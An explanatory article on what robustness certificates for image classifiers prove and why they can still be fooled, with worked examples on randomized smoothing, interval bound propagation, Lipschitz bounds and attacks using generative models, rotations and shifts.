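# Why classifiers with certified robustness can still be fooled

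## What a robustness certificate states and how it is proved

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose coefficients (the weights) come from training on images that people have labelled. In 2013 two research groups independently showed that an attacker can make such a program fail with a change too small for people to notice. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably robust networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), Battista Biggio and colleagues framed the attack as a search for the most damaging change, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that an attacker makes so that a classifier labels it wrongly.

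Defenders developed repairs that worked against the attacks known at the time, but many failed as soon as someone wrote a better attack. The most successful repair is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples while the network is learning and adds them, correctly labelled, to the training images. Even adversarial training leaves the defender with little more than a record of failed attacks, which can mislead. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran a standard attack on a seemingly robust network, starting with an image of a handwritten eight and taking 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify the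 image as a two.

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input, whatever method an attacker uses to search for an exception. Certified classifiers have still failed, often even though the proof was correct. Understanding these failures requires knowing exactly what was proved, which depends on how distance is measured.

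### Distance and threat models

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A change to the image is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. An Lp norm measures the size of the change as a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that change, regardless of how much.

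The choice of norm matters because changes of equal size in one norm can differ greatly in another. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 change of 1.0 is enough to move one pixel by the full 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. In the L∞ norm, the single-pixel change has size 1.0, the largest possible, while the thousand-pixel change has a size of about 0.03.

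A threat model is the set of changes that a defender assumes an attacker can make. Most work on certificates assumes the attacker can make any change whose Lp norm is at most some limit ε. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in the critical paper *Position* that this threat model is appealing because it applies to many kinds of system, makes attacks easy to construct and roughly matches ideas about what people can perceive. But rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves every edge in it, so a change that seems minor to a viewer can be very large in all three norms.

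### The certified statement

Write f for the classifier, x for an image and ε for the limit on the attacker. The certificate for x is a proof of this:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The double bars stand for whichever norm the defender has chosen. The inputs x′ that satisfy the condition make up the certified ball around x, and the ball's radius is called the certified radius. The proof covers every image in the ball, and even a small ball holds far more images than any attack could try. Computer scientists call the formal statement that is proved the specification, and they distinguish it from what the system's users want to be true.

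Users want a correct label, but the true label, the class that people assign to the image, does not appear in the formula. Both sides of the equation are outputs of the classifier. A certificate therefore establishes that a prediction is stable, which Brau and colleagues stress is a different property from being correct. To certify correctness, a method would need the true answer at the moment of use, and they judge that no current approach comes close. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. It satisfies the statement at every x and for any ε, but it is useless. In less extreme cases, a certificate on a mislabelled image is still "technically correct", as Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) put it in *Breaking certified defenses*, and if a ball is large enough to contain images of another class, the constant label is wrong for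 some of the images in it.

The statement is also limited to one ball around one image, in one norm. If an attacker makes a larger change, or a kind of change that is large in that norm, the resulting image is not among the x′ and the proof does not apply to it. Each new input needs its own proof.

Researchers use true labels to measure a classifier's certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that hold a certificate at a stated radius. Certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at radius zero and cannot rise as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. Suppose that a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, that 600 of these hold certificates, and that 50 of the 100 mislabelled images hold certificates too. Its certified accuracy is 60%. A user without true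 labels sees only that an image has a certificate, and on figures like these 50 of every 650 certificates, or one in thirteen, would belong to a wrong answer. Even that estimate assumes that the new images resemble the test images. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, point out that the training methods with the best certified results rely on the same assumption.

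### Randomized smoothing

Exact proofs are possible for small networks. The prover writes the network and the permitted changes as a system of constraints, and a solver either finds a permitted change that alters the classification or shows that none exists. This problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a common component that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. No known method solves every case quickly, and the time needed can grow steeply with the size of the network. Practical certificates use arguments that require less computation but sometimes fail to certify an image even though no such change exists.

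Randomized smoothing is the one that scales most easily, because it never looks inside the network. It labels an input by majority vote over many noisy copies and derives a certified radius from the vote. Start with any classifier, called the base classifier, and an image x. Add to each value of the image an independent random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and record the label that the base classifier gives to the noisy copy. The class that would win this vote over all possible noise is the label of a new classifier, the smoothed one. Let pA be the probability of the winning class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

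R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.84 into about 1, and 0.99 into about 2.326. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the bracket is 2.326 + 2.326, or about 4.65, and R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around x. When an attacker shifts x by some change δ, the whole cloud shifts with it but still overlaps heavily with the old one. The proof uses only the fact that the base classifier gave the winning label to 99% of the old cloud. Among all base classifiers consistent with that figure, the one that would lose the most winning votes after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In this worst case, the winning label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A shift of 0.5 leaves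 the winning label with at least 91% of the votes, and its share can fall to one half only when the shift reaches 1.16. The vote shares alone cannot prove a radius larger than R, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same shares would let the prediction switch.

Nobody can run the vote over all possible noise, so Cohen and colleagues estimated the result from samples. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and then 100,000 fresh ones to estimate its probability. From the count they computed a lower confidence limit for pA, and they took one minus that limit as the upper limit for pB. For the lower limit to reach the 0.99 of the example, the winning class needs roughly 99,100 of the 100,000 votes. If the lower limit does not exceed one half, the vote is too close and the classifier abstains, giving no label. They set the confidence level so that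 the procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that was too large. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method without sampling, argues that even this rate is too high for critical uses and that the thousands or tens of thousands of network runs per image take too much computation. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a useful radius requires one that stays accurate under heavy noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has an L2 length of about 194, more than a hundred times the certified radius in the example, and a network trained only on clean images has had no training on such noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply for such networks, so practitioners also train the base classifier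 on noisy images. The theorem guarantees only the winner of the ideal vote, and near the edge of the ball that winner may lead by a very small margin. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can therefore push the real, finite vote close to a tie and make the classifier abstain at a high rate, without changing the ideal label.

A ball of radius 1.16 excludes some changes that few people would spot. For example, brightening a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 1% of the pixel range adds 0.01 to each of its 150,528 values (supposing that none is already at its maximum). The L2 norm of this change is 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, which is more than three times the radius of the ball. To stay inside the ball, a uniform brightening could add no more than 0.003 to each value, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the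 same label, the procedure could certify a radius of only about 1.9 at this noise level, which is still too small to include the brightened photograph.

The smoothed classifier may still label the brighter photograph correctly, but the certificate does not cover it. An L∞ certificate with radius 8/255, or about 0.03, would cover it, because the same brightening has size 0.01 under that norm. This radius is a standard setting in experiments on small photographs.

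### Interval bound propagation

Certificates in the L∞ norm often come from interval bound propagation, a method that carries upper and lower bounds on every pixel through the network to bound its outputs. A limit of ε in this norm means that each pixel value can change by up to ε in either direction, so the certified ball is a box, which makes the bounds easy to compute at each step.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, a and b, and two classes, and the score of its chosen class exceeds the other score by 2a − b. The label stays the same as long as this margin is positive. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the margin is 1.0. If each input can move by at most ε = 0.1, then 2a changes by at most 0.2 and b by at most 0.1, so the margin is at least 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the method certifies the point. If ε = 0.4, then 2a can change by 0.8 and b by 0.4, so the margin can fall to 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. The method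 issues no certificate, which is correct because the label flips at a = 0.2 and b = 0.6.

For a real network, the method repeats this step at each layer, keeping a centre and a half-width for each value. At a layer that multiplies by a matrix of weights W and adds constants, the centres go through the layer as usual. The half-widths are multiplied by the same matrix with every minus sign removed, because in the worst case all the movements push in the same direction. At a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of each interval. At the output, it computes the smallest possible margin over each rival class and issues a certificate if all these margins are positive. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and it uses no sampling, so the certificate does not carry the 0.1% risk that sampling introduces.

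The bounds this method produces can be loose. Suppose that a hidden layer computes two quantities, u = a + b and v = a + b, and that the margin is u − v + 0.1. The margin is always 0.1, so the label can never change. But at the point above, with ε = 0.1, the method bounds u and v separately, placing each between 0.6 and 1.0. Its lower bound on the margin combines the lowest u with the highest v, giving 0.6 − 1.0 + 0.1 = −0.3, even though u and v are always equal. In a deep network such impossible combinations accumulate from layer to layer, and for a network with ordinary training the final interval is often too wide to prove anything.

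Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by training the network so that the intervals became fairly tight. They penalised the worst-case scores that the intervals allow, alongside the ordinary errors, and raised ε slowly from zero to keep training stable. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3, the share of test images without a certificate for the correct label fell from 19.32% for the best earlier method to 8.05%.

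*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a refinement called CROWN-IBP. It first computes intervals forward through the network. It then works backward from the margin, bounding each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two straight lines, to get a lower bound on the margin that is a linear formula in the original pixels. This formula writes u and v in terms of a and b, so their common part cancels before the method takes the worst case, which makes the bound tighter.

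On the same digits, the refinement cut the share of images without a certificate to 7.02%, compared with 8.21% for training and checking with intervals alone. The result depends heavily on how well the proof method suits the network, so an image may lack a certificate only because the method was unsuitable. When Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller digit classifier with plain intervals, the intervals failed to certify 10.68% of the test images at ε = 0.3, while the backward method on its own, normally the tighter of the two, failed on 65.26%.

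### Lipschitz bounds and false certificates

Another kind of proof uses the network's Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For the margin 2a − b, with distance in the L2 norm, the constant is √5, about 2.24, so a margin of 1.0 cannot fall to zero until the input has moved by at least 1.0/2.24, or about 0.45. For a network, multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole. Each certificate then needs only one run of the network and a division. If the bound is far too high, the certificates are still valid but their radii are tiny, so designers build and train networks to keep the bound low. The method does not yet suit every design. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with certified radii comparable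 to those of older image networks.

Proofs by intervals and by Lipschitz constants usually describe an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds at every step. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a method can bound the ideal network correctly and still fail to bound the deployed one, since even the order in which a processor adds numbers can alter the result. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier based on Lipschitz constants that computes in exact fractions, and proved its code correct with a program verifier. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, then made this certifier issue false certificates, because the network it certifies still rounds. For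 ordinary networks, false certificates appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search at normal radii found none. Murray also simulated an attacker who supplies the network, adding a million to every value in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelling the addition in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but the huge intermediate values cause huge rounding errors on a computer. The altered network labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at an L2 radius of 0.3, and for 24 of these Murray found an image inside the ball with a different label. A certifier can prevent this by increasing the margin it requires by a proven limit on the rounding error anywhere in the ball, though it then certifies somewhat fewer images.

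A false certificate is a different failure from a true certificate that does not protect. A certificate is false when some input inside the ball gets a different label, and better arithmetic or code can fix this. A true certificate, for which the label is constant throughout the ball, fails to protect when the harmful input lies outside the ball, or when the label was wrong to begin with or has become wrong because the true class changed. Debugging cannot fix these failures. Tobler and colleagues found a clear example of a false certificate in an earlier certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson while building their own. The earlier program estimated each layer's Lipschitz constant by repeated multiplication, rescaling the result each time, and added a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. In layers with very small weights, that number was much larger than the true divisor,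 so the estimate came out far too low. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last, which leaves the network's true sensitivity essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly labelled and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58. Within that radius, they constructed adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images.

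## Digits drawn from scratch that fooled the first certified networks

An attacker can get outside a certified ball by generating a new image instead of altering an existing one. Song, Kushman and colleagues tried this in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) on two of the earliest certified networks, both MNIST digit classifiers. J. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong built one, and Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang built the other. Each group trained its network to reduce a proven upper limit on the harm an attacker could do, and certified it against L∞ changes of up to 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

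Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any input that people can label and that the classifier labels wrongly. The definition doesn't require a starting image or a limit on distance from one, so it includes the usual small-change adversarial examples but is much broader. In their example, an attacker limited to small changes might put stickers on an existing stop sign, while a less limited attacker could manufacture a new sign, with a different font or size, that drivers still recognise and a classifier misreads.

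### Searching a generative model for a misread digit

This kind of attack needs new images whose true labels the attacker can predict. Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator to make more realistic images. Their GAN was class-conditional, meaning the generator also receives a label. Given the label 3 and a random list z, it draws a three, and a different z produces a different three. They trained it on all of MNIST, including the test images, because they assumed attackers can collect plenty of data.

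The search changes z and keeps the label fixed. It starts from a random list, draws the corresponding three and feeds it to the target classifier. It then calculates how to change each entry of z to make the classifier more confident in some other digit, and repeats this for 100 steps. A penalty applies to any entry that moves more than 0.1 from its starting value. Without it, the search might end at the same three every time. If the classifier still labels the image a 3, the search starts again from a new list. For attacks on classifiers of house numbers and faces, Song and colleagues also rewarded images that a separate classifier still assigned to the intended class. They did not use this reward for the digits, so they relied only on the generator's training to keep the images looking like threes.

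Small changes to z can fool the classifier because their effects add up. Song and colleagues argue this for an idealised case in which the classifier's score is nearly linear in z. If 100 entries of z each have a weight of 1, moving each by 0.1 in the harmful direction changes the score by 10.

The resulting image need not be near any test image. An MNIST digit is a stroke with values near 1 on a background of 0, so moving the stroke sideways by one pixel changes some pixels by nearly 1. That is an L∞ distance of about ten times the certified radius. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, measured how far digits from their own GAN were from the training images. They picked ten digits that looked much like the training images, and the smallest distance they found to any training image was 0.838 in the L∞ norm and 508 of the 784 pixels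 in the L0 norm.

A fresh certificate for the generated digit itself would not help, since it would only protect the wrong label.

### What the percentages mean

Song and colleagues made 1,000 images per digit to try to fool each network. They paid five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label each image as a digit or as showing no proper digit, and took the majority vote as the true label. In a trial on real MNIST images, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official label.

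| | Kolter and Wong network | Raghunathan and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test digits | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| Certified upper limit on error at ε = 0.1 | 5.8% | 35.0% |
| Generated images that raters confirmed, all digits | 88.8% | 86.6% |
| Generated images that raters confirmed, ones only | 57.3% | 48.3% |

The table's figures of 5.8% and 88.8% for the first network measure different things, so they do not show that the attack raised its error rate from one to the other. The 5.8% is the certified limit on the network's error rate on ordinary test digits when an attacker changes each pixel by at most 0.1. The 88.8% comes from the attack's generated images, and the search kept only those that the network did not label as the intended digit. It is the share of these images in which raters saw the intended digit. In the other 11.2% they saw another digit or none,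 so the network may sometimes have been right. Raters rejected about half of the ones but accepted more than 96% of the eights.

Song and colleagues do not report how often the search had to restart, so the percentages do not show how hard it was to find a misread digit. Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring an ordinary error rate. They took digits made to fool a third network, trained adversarially but not certified, kept the ones that raters confirmed, and gave them to the two certified networks. The Kolter and Wong network labelled 84.3% of them correctly and the other network 77.1%. When the attack also added pixel noise of up to 0.3, the figures were 63.0% and 78.1%. Both networks did clearly worse than on ordinary digits but still labelled most of the images correctly.

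A simpler way to leave the ball is to make a larger pixel change to a real digit. Song and colleagues found that a standard attack needed a limit of 0.31 to succeed 86.0% of the time against Raghunathan and colleagues' network, and a limit of 0.2 to succeed 83.5% of the time against the other. But raters who saw an altered digit next to a real one picked out the altered digit 92.9% and 87.6% of the time for the two networks. They picked out the generated digits less often, 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, though still more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

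### Whether the defences were broken

Song and colleagues write that their result "does not mean the original defense is broken", because they assume a different threat model. As a statement about the proofs, this must be correct. If a generated three had landed inside the certified ball of a correctly classified three, the network would have classified it as a three and the search would have rejected it. Every misclassified three that the attack found was therefore outside all of those balls.

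The statement is less reassuring to someone who uses the classifier. Cullen and colleagues complain that certificates are presented as guarantees against adversarial manipulation when they cover only a calculated region. How much this matters depends on what the attacker controls. A certificate against small changes is well suited to cases where an attacker tampers with someone else's image. It is poorly suited to a bank that reads handwritten cheques, because a forger writes the whole cheque and has no reason to stay close to a digit in the bank's test set.

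One possible defence is to add correctly labelled generated digits to the training images, which works against the original attack. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) report in an appendix to *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that this raised an uncertified digit classifier's accuracy on such images from 12.8% to 84.5%, but lowered its accuracy on clean digits from 99.5% to 98.2%. Dunn and colleagues also found that this defence quickly stopped the original attack, whose generator stays fixed once the attack begins.

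They then built an adaptive attack, which tunes the generator's weights to produce realistic images that the target misclassifies. In each round, they trained the classifier on 80,000 new adversarial digits, then tuned a fresh copy of the generator against it. After 30 rounds, tuning could still raise the share of generated images that fooled the classifier above 80%. The retrained classifier had no certificate, and its retraining had covered only the kinds of digit that earlier generators produced.

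Dunn and colleagues also attacked the Kolter and Wong network. Raters confirmed the intended digit in 80% of the images it misread, compared with 90% for a network with no robustness training, so the certified network was somewhat harder to fool. Without tuning, the generator produced far fewer misread images, and raters confirmed the intended digit in only 66% of them.

### A smoothed classifier for photographs

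Poursaeed and colleagues moved from digits to photographs, and from the early certified networks to randomized smoothing. Their generator, StyleGAN, has style variables, which control features such as viewpoint, shape and colour, and noise variables, which control fine detail. The attack starts with a generated picture, for example of a car or a cat, and adjusts one set of variables until the classifier makes a mistake, usually within 2 to 10 steps. Poursaeed and colleagues note that the original and final pictures look similar but are far apart in Lp distance.

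They tested 400 pictures of each kind on a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5, counting any ImageNet class that fitted the object as correct. The classifier labelled 63.1% of clean images correctly, but only 37.8% of the noise-based images and 21.7% of the style-based ones. In a separate check on twelve classes, with three raters per image, the majority vote matched the intended class for 99.7% of noise-based and 98.7% of style-based images, so the drop in accuracy is unlikely to come from images that no longer showed the intended object.

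These figures are accuracies over whole sets of images, so unlike the digit percentages, they can be compared with one another. They may understate the danger, because the smoothed classifier was probably tested on images made to fool a different network. For cars and cats, Poursaeed and colleagues name an ordinary, unsmoothed network as the target of their attack, and whenever they tested the target itself, its accuracy was 0%. A direct attack on the smoothed classifier might lower its accuracy further.

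Poursaeed and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their attack can "break" the certified defence. The experiment doesn't show any label changing inside a certified ball, whose L2 radius at this noise level is at most about 1.9. A later version of the work, *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), describes the same result more carefully, as an attacker bypassing a defence by switching to a new threat model.

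### Diffusion models

Many newer attacks use diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it in small steps until an image appears. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues eighteen papers that use such models to attack image classifiers. In *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023), the diffusion model steers the picture towards its true class, and after each step the attack adds a small push that makes the target classifier more likely to output a chosen wrong label. Dai and colleagues argue that many small pushes spoil the picture less than the changes a GAN attack makes to z. They warn that GAN attacks often produce pictures that actually show the wrong class. The classifier is then right, but the picture still counts towards the attack's success rate.

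Dai and colleagues made images to fool an ordinary network and then tested them on a smoothed one. The attack succeeded 47.6% of the time when success required a particular wrong label and 82.8% when any wrong label counted. A GAN attack reached 34.5%, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of small-change attacks, reached 38.9%. Even AutoAttack's successes do not contradict a certificate, because its L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of about 12 on a 224 by 224 colour image, more than six times the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.5.

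*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) gives the most direct result of that year. Its attack also pushes the picture towards a wrong label at each step, and it can copy in the most important regions of a reference photograph so that the result resembles the photograph. Huang and Tang report a 73.8% success rate against randomized smoothing, compared with 71.2% for the method of Dai and colleagues and 36.7% for a standard small-change attack.

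These numbers are hard to interpret. Huang and Tang give neither the noise level nor any certified radii, and they judge their pictures by automatic quality scores instead of human raters. They assume each picture matches the label they gave the generator, an assumption that failed for about one in nine of the digits made against the Kolter and Wong network. They also don't report the smoothed classifier's error rate on clean images. That rate was 36.9% in the test by Poursaeed and colleagues, so when an attack counts any wrong label as a success, some of its successes may be mistakes the classifier would have made anyway.

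Researchers have mostly tested other recent attacks on defences that come without a proof. Both *NatADiff* (2025) and *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) report tests against DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and regenerates it with a diffusion model to try to remove the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed compare attacks on five criteria, which include evading defences but not certified radii. The evidence on certified classifiers from 2025 and 2026 is therefore thin, though it fits the earlier results. A convincing test would attack the certified classifier directly, report the radii and have people label the pictures.

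Defenders also use diffusion models, to generate extra training images. Brau and colleagues report that this has raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks by up to 8 percentage points. In one measurement on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points, so further gains soon require enormous numbers of images.

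## Rotated and shifted images

An attacker can get outside a certified ball without a generative model, by slightly rotating or shifting an ordinary test image. Such changes, called semantic transformations, alter many pixels but leave the subject of the image the same. A car rotated by 10° is still a car, as *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) points out, but the rotation is a large change in every Lp norm.

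### How much movement fits inside a ball

An idealised digit one might be a white stroke 20 pixels tall and 3 wide, with sharp edges, on a black background. Sliding it one pixel to the right turns 20 black pixels white on one side and 20 white pixels black on the other. The change has an L0 size of 40, an L2 size of √40 (about 6.3) and an L∞ size of 1, the largest possible. Certificates for digits usually stop at an L∞ radius of 0.3 or 0.4, and the L2 radius in the worked example of randomized smoothing was 1.16.

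These balls contain only tiny movements. When an edge falls partway across a pixel, image software gives that pixel an intermediate grey, so sliding the stroke by 0.3 pixels changes its edge pixels by about 0.3. An L∞ radius of 0.3 therefore covers a slide of 0.3 pixels. If the stroke turns about its middle, its ends move furthest, and a turn of 1.8° moves them 0.3 pixels. The L2 ball of radius 1.16 also covers turns only up to about 1.8°. For photographs, the usual L∞ radius is only 8/255, which allows an edge whose two sides differ by half the pixel range to move only about 0.06 pixels.

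A larger ball would not solve the problem. An L∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so only a classifier that always gives the same answer could be certified at that radius. Even a radius of 0.5 is too large, because a uniform mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every other image and would need to be labelled both a three and an eight. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ball large enough to contain the moved images also contains so many others that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove robustness.

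### Searching for a harmful rotation

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) measured how badly networks handle rotated and shifted images. The attacker could rotate each image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. The strongest attack was a grid search that tried 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 versions of each image, and counted a failure if the network mislabelled any of them. This attack needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

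| Network | Unchanged images | One random movement | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

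An ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76% to 31% under the worst combination of rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to movement are largely independent. The CIFAR-10 rows fit that conclusion, but in the digit networks L∞ training cut accuracy under the worst shift by more than half, which suggests that it can reduce robustness to movement. When they added L∞ noise to the moved images, accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the drops from each attack alone.

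The worst of 775 attempts is a strict test, and a single random movement lowered the ordinary digit network's accuracy by only 5 percentage points. But an attacker does not need many attempts, since ten random ones were enough to lower the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.1%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 91.8% to under 7% when Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested on images with a black border wide enough to prevent any of the picture from being cut off.

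The usual way of attacking a network would have missed most of these failures. Attacks on pixel values follow the slope of the network's error and usually find nearly the worst case. For rotations and shifts, the error has many small peaks where such a search gets stuck. After 200 steps, it had reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only to 62.7%, compared with 2.8% for the grid search. A grid search can also miss harmful angles, because they are scattered and can lie between the angles it tries.

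The L∞ networks in these experiments were adversarially trained and had no certificates. Most other experiments on the question also used such networks, so the evidence that robustness to pixel changes does not extend to rotations and shifts comes mainly from uncertified networks. The geometry of Lp balls shows that an Lp certificate cannot rule out such failures, but not how often a certified network would make them.

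### Do the two kinds of robustness conflict?

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can we have it all?* that as a network becomes more robust to rotation, it becomes less robust to adversarial pixel changes, and vice versa. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and tested each on images rotated by a random angle of up to 180° in either direction, and on upright images under an L∞ attack of 8/255. Training on rotated images gave 83.8% accuracy on rotated images and 0% under attack. Adversarial training gave 33.1% on rotated images and 44.9% under attack. Training for both at once gave 53.7% and 32.8%, and accuracy on unchanged images fell to 54.6%, from 92.9% with ordinary training.

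Training for rotation and attacks one after the other did not help, because the network lost what it had learned first. A gradual schedule worked better. Kamath and colleagues started with a network trained on rotated images, then gradually widened the range of angles from 120° to 180° and increased the attack size from 2/255 to 8/255. The network's accuracy was 63.0% on rotated images, 37.2% under attack and 66.6% on unchanged images. Part of the conflict therefore comes from the training procedure, though the best network was still far below the specialists on each test.

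These figures are weaker evidence that L∞ training itself harms rotation robustness. The ordinary network scored only 34.0% on rotated images, so adversarial training lowered the score by less than one point. Kamath and colleagues found stronger evidence on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the pixel changes used in adversarial training grew larger, a smaller share of images kept their label when rotated.

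They also prove a trade-off for an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input contains one number that equals the label with probability p and many others that are each weakly correlated with it. Combining the weakly correlated numbers gives high accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all of their correlations with a tiny change to each number. In this model, a rotation leaves the first number in place and moves the others around. If a classifier has accuracy s on randomly rotated inputs, its accuracy under an L∞ attack is at most 1 − s(1 − p)/p. For p = 0.6 and s = 0.95, the limit is about 37%. The trade-off arises because the one number that the attacker can't reverse is an unreliable predictor of the label. As p approaches 1, the limit approaches 100%.

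The conflict can also arise when the reliable feature is the one that moves. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for one such task. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction can put the feature in any of 49 positions. A classifier can withstand the shifts by ignoring all 49 positions, but it then loses the feature that protects it from L∞ noise. If it relies on the feature, a shift can hide that feature among the others.

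Building shift invariance into a network can also make it less robust to adversarial attacks. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) analyses linear classifiers whose answer stays the same under every circular shift, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite one. Such a classifier must give every pixel equal weight, so it can respond only to average brightness. Suppose two MNIST digits differ in total brightness by the equivalent of ten white pixels and the boundary lies halfway between them. An attacker can cross it by changing each of the 784 pixels by just over 5/784, or about 0.006. Real networks are not linear, but the paper shows that in some simple cases very wide shift-invariant networks also end up with linear boundaries.

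### Smoothing the angle

A certificate for rotation replaces the ball with a range of angles. It guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every version of the image turned by up to, say, 30° in either direction. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, get such a certificate by adding noise to the angle instead of the pixels. They rotate many copies of the image by random angles drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels each copy, and the most common label wins. The formula for the certified radius stays the same, but the radius is now in degrees. If σ = 30°, and the winning label gets 84% of the votes and the runner-up 16%, the radius is (30/2) × (1 + 1), or 30°.

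The proof works only if rotations add up. If the attacker turns the image by 15° and the smoothing then turns it by another 10°, the result must be the same as a single turn of 25°. This is true of a rigid object but not of a grid of pixels. To rotate an image, software finds the point in the old image that each pixel of the new one came from. That point usually falls between pixels, so the software fills in a weighted average of the four nearest, a rule called bilinear interpolation. Each rotation blurs the image slightly, so rotating it in two steps blurs it twice instead of once.

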